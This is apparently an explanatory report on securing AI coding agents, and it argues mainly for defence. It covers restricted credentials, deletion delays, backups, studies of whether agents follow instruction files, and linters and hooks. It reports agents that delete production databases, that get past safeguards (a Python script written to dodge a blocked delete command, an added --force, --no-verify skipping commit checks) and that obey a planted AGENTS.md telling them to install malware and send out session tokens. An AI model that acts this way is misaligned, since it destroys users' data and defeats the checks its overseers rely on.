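Limiting the agents' access to the development environment would have worked in all four cases. It doesn't depend on recognising dangerous commands, which is difficult when there are many ways to do the same thing. Grigorev mentions a post about someone who had blocked a command for deleting files, but OpenAI's Codex wrote a Python script that deleted them.

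The drawback is that somebody else has to make changes to production. Grigorev says he would use separate AWS accounts if he had a larger team, but he works alone and decided that the extra administration wasn't worth it. But he gave the new website its own Terraform project, so running `terraform destroy` in one project leaves the other running.

A job like Crane's needs access to production, but only to domains, so the provider has to offer tokens limited by operation as well. If the provider doesn't, a credential proxy that forwards only domain requests could serve the same purpose. Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose the workspaces and projects. A fixed set of tools can still include a dangerous one, much as LlamaIndex's allowlist included pandas, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set makes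 it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Old tokens are a separate problem because they keep working long after people forget what they can do. Datta (2026) reports in *Railway's security incident* that Railway cancelled all API and project tokens created before 21 October 2026, but only because of an unrelated security breach.

### Delays and confirmations

Railway's API now waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume, and it delays deleting the backups too. This would have helped PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes. The service would still have gone down, but he could have undone the deletion himself. A delay is less useful when nobody checks the database over a long weekend. It also doesn't protect against commands that delete tables but leave the volume in place.

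Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the request by text message or email. Typing the name would be a poor safeguard, because an agent that can find a volume's ID can probably find its name. Approval by text message or email would be better, provided the agent can't read the owner's messages.

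Much of an API's legitimate traffic comes from automated scripts, and those that remove temporary test systems would stop working if a person had to confirm every deletion. Delaying deletions lets these scripts continue and leaves time to correct a mistake, which may be why Railway chose a delay. A provider could also require approval only for deletions in production.

Warnings in command-line tools are easier for an agent to get past. Madden says that when a warning stops an automated run, the error message often includes the option that skips it, such as `--force`. An agent trying to finish its task is likely to add that option and run the command again. In Prisma 8, the option to proceed allows only the deletions listed in the current plan. Madden acknowledges that this can't stop an agent with the database password from connecting to the database directly.

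The protection that Grigorev added has a similar limit. Both Terraform and AWS now block deletion of his database until someone switches the protection off. He notes that a command can do that too, so an agent with enough access could switch it off and then delete the database.

### Backups in another place

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had backups, but each lost access to them in the same operation that deleted its database. In the DataTalks.Club case, AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it after 24 hours. One table in it had 1,943,200 rows. He had to upgrade his support plan to get a quick reply, and the upgrade added about 10% to his bill.

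Customers can't rely on copies that they can't see or restore. Grigorev now exports a backup every night to a separate storage service, outside both the database and Terraform. Each night a script also creates a new database from the latest backup, counts the rows in a table to check that it works, and keeps that copy ready until the next night. If the backups stopped working, he would find out the next morning rather than months later.

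Backups in a separate location also need separate access permissions. Grigorev's exports are in the same AWS account as the database, so an agent with permission over the whole account might delete them as well. He has turned on versioning, which keeps earlier copies of deleted files. A stricter setup would let the backup job add copies but not remove old ones, and would keep the credential that can remove them off any machine where an agent works.

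## Whether agents obey written security rules

The deletions at PocketOS and Replit show that agents can break written rules, but not how often they do. Experiments are a better guide, although most measure something slightly different from obedience to a security rule.

### How many instruction files mention security

For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 projects on GitHub. Two people read a random sample of 332 files and sorted the contents into 16 categories, and a third settled disagreements. Only 14.8% of the sampled files, about 49, mentioned security, while 75.9% explained how to run the project's tests. In the whole collection, the share mentioning security is probably between 11% and 19%.

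Probably fewer files than that contain the three rules, because the researchers' security category covers any mention of security. Their example of the category explains which users of a program can see which services. But they searched only the main folder of each project, so they would have missed rules that developers keep in subfolders or in personal files on their own computers.

The median file had about 340 to 540 words, depending on the agent. Developers tended to add a few instructions at a time and rarely deleted any, so a security rule is usually a line or two in a file that keeps growing.

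### Instructions about tools and formatting

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested how much instruction files change an agent's work. They gave 438 programming tasks to coding agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. On the 138 tasks where the project's developers had written an instruction file, the agents solved 2.4% more tasks on average with the file than without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Model-generated files made no significant difference either, and they raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20%.

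*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026), a smaller test on three Python projects, also found no improvement in correctness, but it could not rule out a benefit of up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

However, the agents had not ignored the instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a program that manages Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Part of that gap may exist because a file is more likely to mention uv if the project already uses it. But the agents also ran more tests and used more of a project's own tools when they had an instruction file. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that agents generally follow the instructions, and that the extra testing and exploration explain the higher cost.

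Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues looked at two projects that had added a rule to indent code by four spaces. In the project using Claude Code, the share of agent-added lines that broke the rule fell from 61% before it was introduced to 11% afterwards. In the project using GitHub Copilot, the share fell from 20% to 8%. Two projects are too few to prove that the rule caused the change, but the drops are large and in the expected direction.

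In the Claude Code project, 939 lines still had the wrong indentation. That only makes the code untidy, but breaking a security rule even once can be serious, because a single line containing a database password can expose every customer's data.

### Security reminders and working code

*BaxBench* (2025) measured whether security reminders make generated code safer. It tested 11 models, the newest from early 2025, on 392 tasks: writing small web servers for 28 purposes in each of 14 programming frameworks. Each model wrote its program in a single reply and could not run or correct the code as an agent can. The researchers then checked whether each program worked and tried attacks that security experts had prepared. About half of each model's working programs were vulnerable. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced a working and secure program 35% of the time.

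The researchers repeated the test with two other prompts. One added a general reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The other also described the specific weaknesses that the task was likely to lead to. They called the second prompt unrealistic because a developer would have to foresee every weakness.

One task was a calculator similar to LangChain's, except that users typed the sum themselves. A model could finish it quickly by passing the user's text to eval. The table gives the share of all the models' working programs that had each weakness.

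| Weakness | No reminder | General reminder | Weakness described |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator runs a user's code | 46% | 23% | 4% |
| A user can overload the calculator | 57% | 34% | 13% |
| A user can insert false entries in a log | 100% | 96% | 32% |
| A program for storing secrets protects credentials badly | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The first row is the most direct evidence for the eval rule. Like the most detailed prompt, the rule identifies exactly what to avoid, but it doesn't require a developer to foresee anything about the project. The last row shows that describing a weakness can also have no effect.

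Weaker models needed security reminders most. On tasks where code injection was possible, 81% of the working programs from Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest model, allowed it when the prompt had no reminder. Describing the weakness in the prompt reduced this to 30%. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had no such flaws under any of the prompts.

Secure calculator programs were about 15% longer than vulnerable ones, and the most detailed prompt generally reduced the number of programs that worked at all.

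Reminders helped much less in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on larger projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review.) The researchers chose 186 features that human programmers had once written with a vulnerability and later fixed. They removed each feature's code, asked an agent to write it again, and tested whether the new code worked and was secure. The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025.

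Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent, an open-source agent, produced the most working code. It completed 57% of the tasks, but its code both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8%, even though the prompt included a general reminder about security. Every task involved a feature that people had previously got wrong, so the result doesn't mean that most code from agents is insecure.

Zhao and colleagues then tried stronger prompts on the same agent. With the general reminder, the agent had completed 106 tasks, 22 of them securely (counts are converted from percentages). When it first had to list the weaknesses a task might involve, it completed 93, 27 of them securely. Losing 13 working solutions is a large loss for five more secure ones. When the prompt told it the actual type of weakness, it completed 103, 28 of them securely. The agent tried each task once per prompt, so the gains of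 five and six secure solutions could be partly luck.

One of the tasks suggests why these flaws are harder to prevent than a call to eval. The agent had to write the password check for Django, a Python web framework. If an account has no usable password, the safe version still does a dummy calculation so that login attempts take about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately, and an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist. Knowing the general type of weakness isn't much help unless the agent works out where it applies. To avoid eval in a calculator, a model only has to choose a different, well-known method. The two studies also used different models and kinds of task, which could explain some of the contrast.

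Newer models may need fewer reminders, but better programming doesn't guarantee better security. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro completed twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four models could complete, an average of 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure across three agents, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither study covers the models developers were using in late 2026.

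### Prohibitions during long tasks

None of these experiments tests a rule such as "never connect to the production database" over a long session. In the test by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents took between 12 and 57 steps per task on average, and most of the instructions whose effects were measured required an action, such as running the tests or using uv. An agent can follow such an instruction once and be done, but a prohibition applies at every step, including the one where breaking it would be the quickest way to complete the task.

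The TicketOracle experiment comes closer to testing whether agents obey written rules, because its prompt banned all but a few web addresses. Only Llama 3.3 broke that rule, but each trial was a short chat.

An experiment to test whether agents obey a written ban on using production credentials could give an agent a long task in a staging environment, make the staging password fail, and leave a production credential where the agent can find it. Researchers would count how often the agent used the credential with and without the ban. The runs without the ban are essential because if the agent never uses the credential anyway, the ban would seem to work even if it had no effect.

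Long tasks give an agent more chances to break a rule. If agents broke one in 1 of every 1,000 commands, a team whose agents ran 1,000 commands a day could expect about one violation a day. Some agents also summarise the earlier conversation to save space. Gloaguen and colleagues set Qwen Code to do this when 60% of its context was full. A summary might leave out an order that the developer gave in the chat, as Lemkin did with his code freeze. An instruction file is a safer place for such an order if the agent reloads the file after summarising.

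### When an attacker writes the instructions

An agent's obedience to written instructions is useful only if the right person wrote them. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which keep a user signed in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

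The company couldn't establish how the file had arrived. It suspects that a browser saved it from a compromised website, because sites can put some types of file in Downloads without a click. The company reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code, and argued that their makers have no bug to fix, since the agents are supposed to load `AGENTS.md`. The experiments on tools and indentation don't support TechRadar's broader claim that agents will act on anything in the file, though an attacker needs only one agent to comply.

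Forever Security advises developers not to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and to read any instruction file they didn't write, including those in projects copied from GitHub, before an agent does. It also advises them to check the agent's settings for changes they didn't make, such as a new address for the model's API, which could send the agent's requests to an attacker.

In *Secure Vibe Coding*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Huang, Harkati and colleagues (2025) warned that attackers can hide instructions in rule files using characters that editors don't display. Someone reading the file may therefore miss these instructions. The article recommends reviewing changes to rule files as carefully as changes to code and using software to look for invisible characters.

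An attacker can also change instructions stored in a user's account rather than in a project. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, studied ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, which ChatGPT adds to every prompt from an account. Someone with a stolen password could edit them to make the model write vulnerable code. In June 2025, ChatGPT didn't notify the account's owner of a change, even one made from another continent. The researchers also built a browser extension that could alter a user's prompts or the code ChatGPT returned.

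The study tested both methods on people with programming and security experience. Seven of the eight participants in the Custom Instructions test missed the vulnerabilities, as did 10 of the 13 in the extension test. The groups were small and used ChatGPT's website rather than a coding agent. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that a developer reading an agent's code would notice that somebody had changed the agent's instructions.

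Tools and skills carry instructions too. OX Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or "tool poisoning" (malicious instructions in the text that a tool presents to the model). Of the flagged skills, 26% did, and 44% had instructions to send data out. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, so a scanner that looked only for malicious install scripts would have missed them.

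OX's figures are shares of the flagged components, not of all components. If a company flagged 100 of 10,000 servers and found poisoned instructions in 22, the rate among all servers would be 0.22%. The figures are therefore more useful for showing what a malicious skill contains than for estimating how likely a developer is to install one.

### Linters, commit scanners and edit hooks

A check outside the model works the same way whatever instructions the model has read. The usual check for the eval rule is a linter, a program that inspects source code for mistakes without running it. The crudest version searches the text for `eval(` and `exec(`, which flags some safe code and misses some unsafe code.

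PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks, has a method called `model.eval()` that prepares a network for use after training. In JavaScript, `regex.exec(text)` searches a piece of text for a pattern. Neither runs a string as code, but the search flags both. It would miss this:

```python
calculate = eval
result = calculate(cell)
```

Here `calculate` is another name for `eval`, so Python runs whatever is in the cell. The text `eval(` never appears.

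A better linter parses the code into a syntax tree, as LangChain's arithmetic evaluator does. This one finds direct calls:

```python
import ast

def find_calls(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if (isinstance(node, ast.Call)
                and isinstance(node.func, ast.Name)
                and node.func.id in ("eval", "exec")):
            print("Check line", node.lineno)
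```

In the tree, `model.eval()` is a call to an attribute of `model`, so the linter ignores it. For the same reason, it ignores `builtins.eval`, even though that is Python's own eval. The table compares the two methods.

| Code | Can it run outside text as code? | Text search | Syntax-tree linter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eval(cell)` | Yes | Flags it | Flags it |
| `eval("3 * 7")` | No, the text is fixed | False alarm | False alarm |
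| `model.eval()` | No | False alarm | Passes it |
| `calculate = eval`, then `calculate(cell)` | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |
| `builtins.eval(cell)` | Yes | Flags it | Misses it |
| `pickle.load(upload)` | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |

A developer could extend the linter to flag any use of the name `eval`, which would catch the renamed function, and add separate rules for `builtins` and pickles. But the linter would miss any dangerous function that wasn't on its list, just as LLMSmith missed functions that weren't on its own. *BaxBench* used real attacks partly because studies have found classes of vulnerability that automatic code inspection doesn't detect.

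Git can run a scanner before each commit and cancel the commit if the scanner finds a secret. The scanner will miss some secrets, as Apiiro's test showed, and anyone making a commit, including an agent, can skip the check with `--no-verify`. A second scan on the server that receives the code is harder to avoid, provided the agent can't change the server's settings.

In Claude Code, a developer can catch violations even earlier with a hook, a script that inspects each edit before the agent makes it. If the script rejects an edit, Claude Code blocks it and passes the reason to the model, which can try something else. The agent can then replace an eval call within seconds, before writing other code that depends on it.

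But a hook on the editing tool doesn't run when the agent writes a file with a shell command. The developer needs another hook for the shell, or a linter that checks the finished files. Hooks are also part of the agent's configuration, so the agent shouldn't have permission to change them. For the production rule, hooks are a weak substitute for restricted credentials, because a script that checks for dangerous commands could easily have missed the one in the Claude Opus 5 case.

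### Reasons to keep written rules

A written rule takes a few words and influences the code before any check runs. Huang and colleagues argue this for rules in Cursor, and the calculator results support it. When the prompt described code injection, 96% of the working calculators were free of it, so a linter would have rejected few of them. Without a reminder, a linter would have rejected nearly half, and the agent would have had to try again after each rejection.

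Written rules can also cover cases that are hard to check with a linter. A simple linter can flag `eval(cell)` but can't determine whether the cell came from a supplier or from the developer. A model that has read the rest of the project may be able to. The rule also applies to unlisted functions, if the model recognises that they do the same thing as `eval`.

Longer guidance isn't necessarily better. Huang and colleagues propose an eight-part framework in which the agent considers the risks before writing anything, but their article includes no test of it. In the closest experiment, Zhao and colleagues had the agent list possible weaknesses first, and it completed fewer tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to requirements that the agent wouldn't find elsewhere in the project.

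A short rule can also give the agent a safe way to do the job. In the seed shop, a ban on eval would leave the agent to decide what to do with a discount such as `0.9 * price`, and it might choose another function that runs code. The shop could avoid that with a line like this in `AGENTS.md`:

```
Discounts are plain percentages. Convert them to numbers and reject
anything else. Never pass a cell to eval, exec or a shell.
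```
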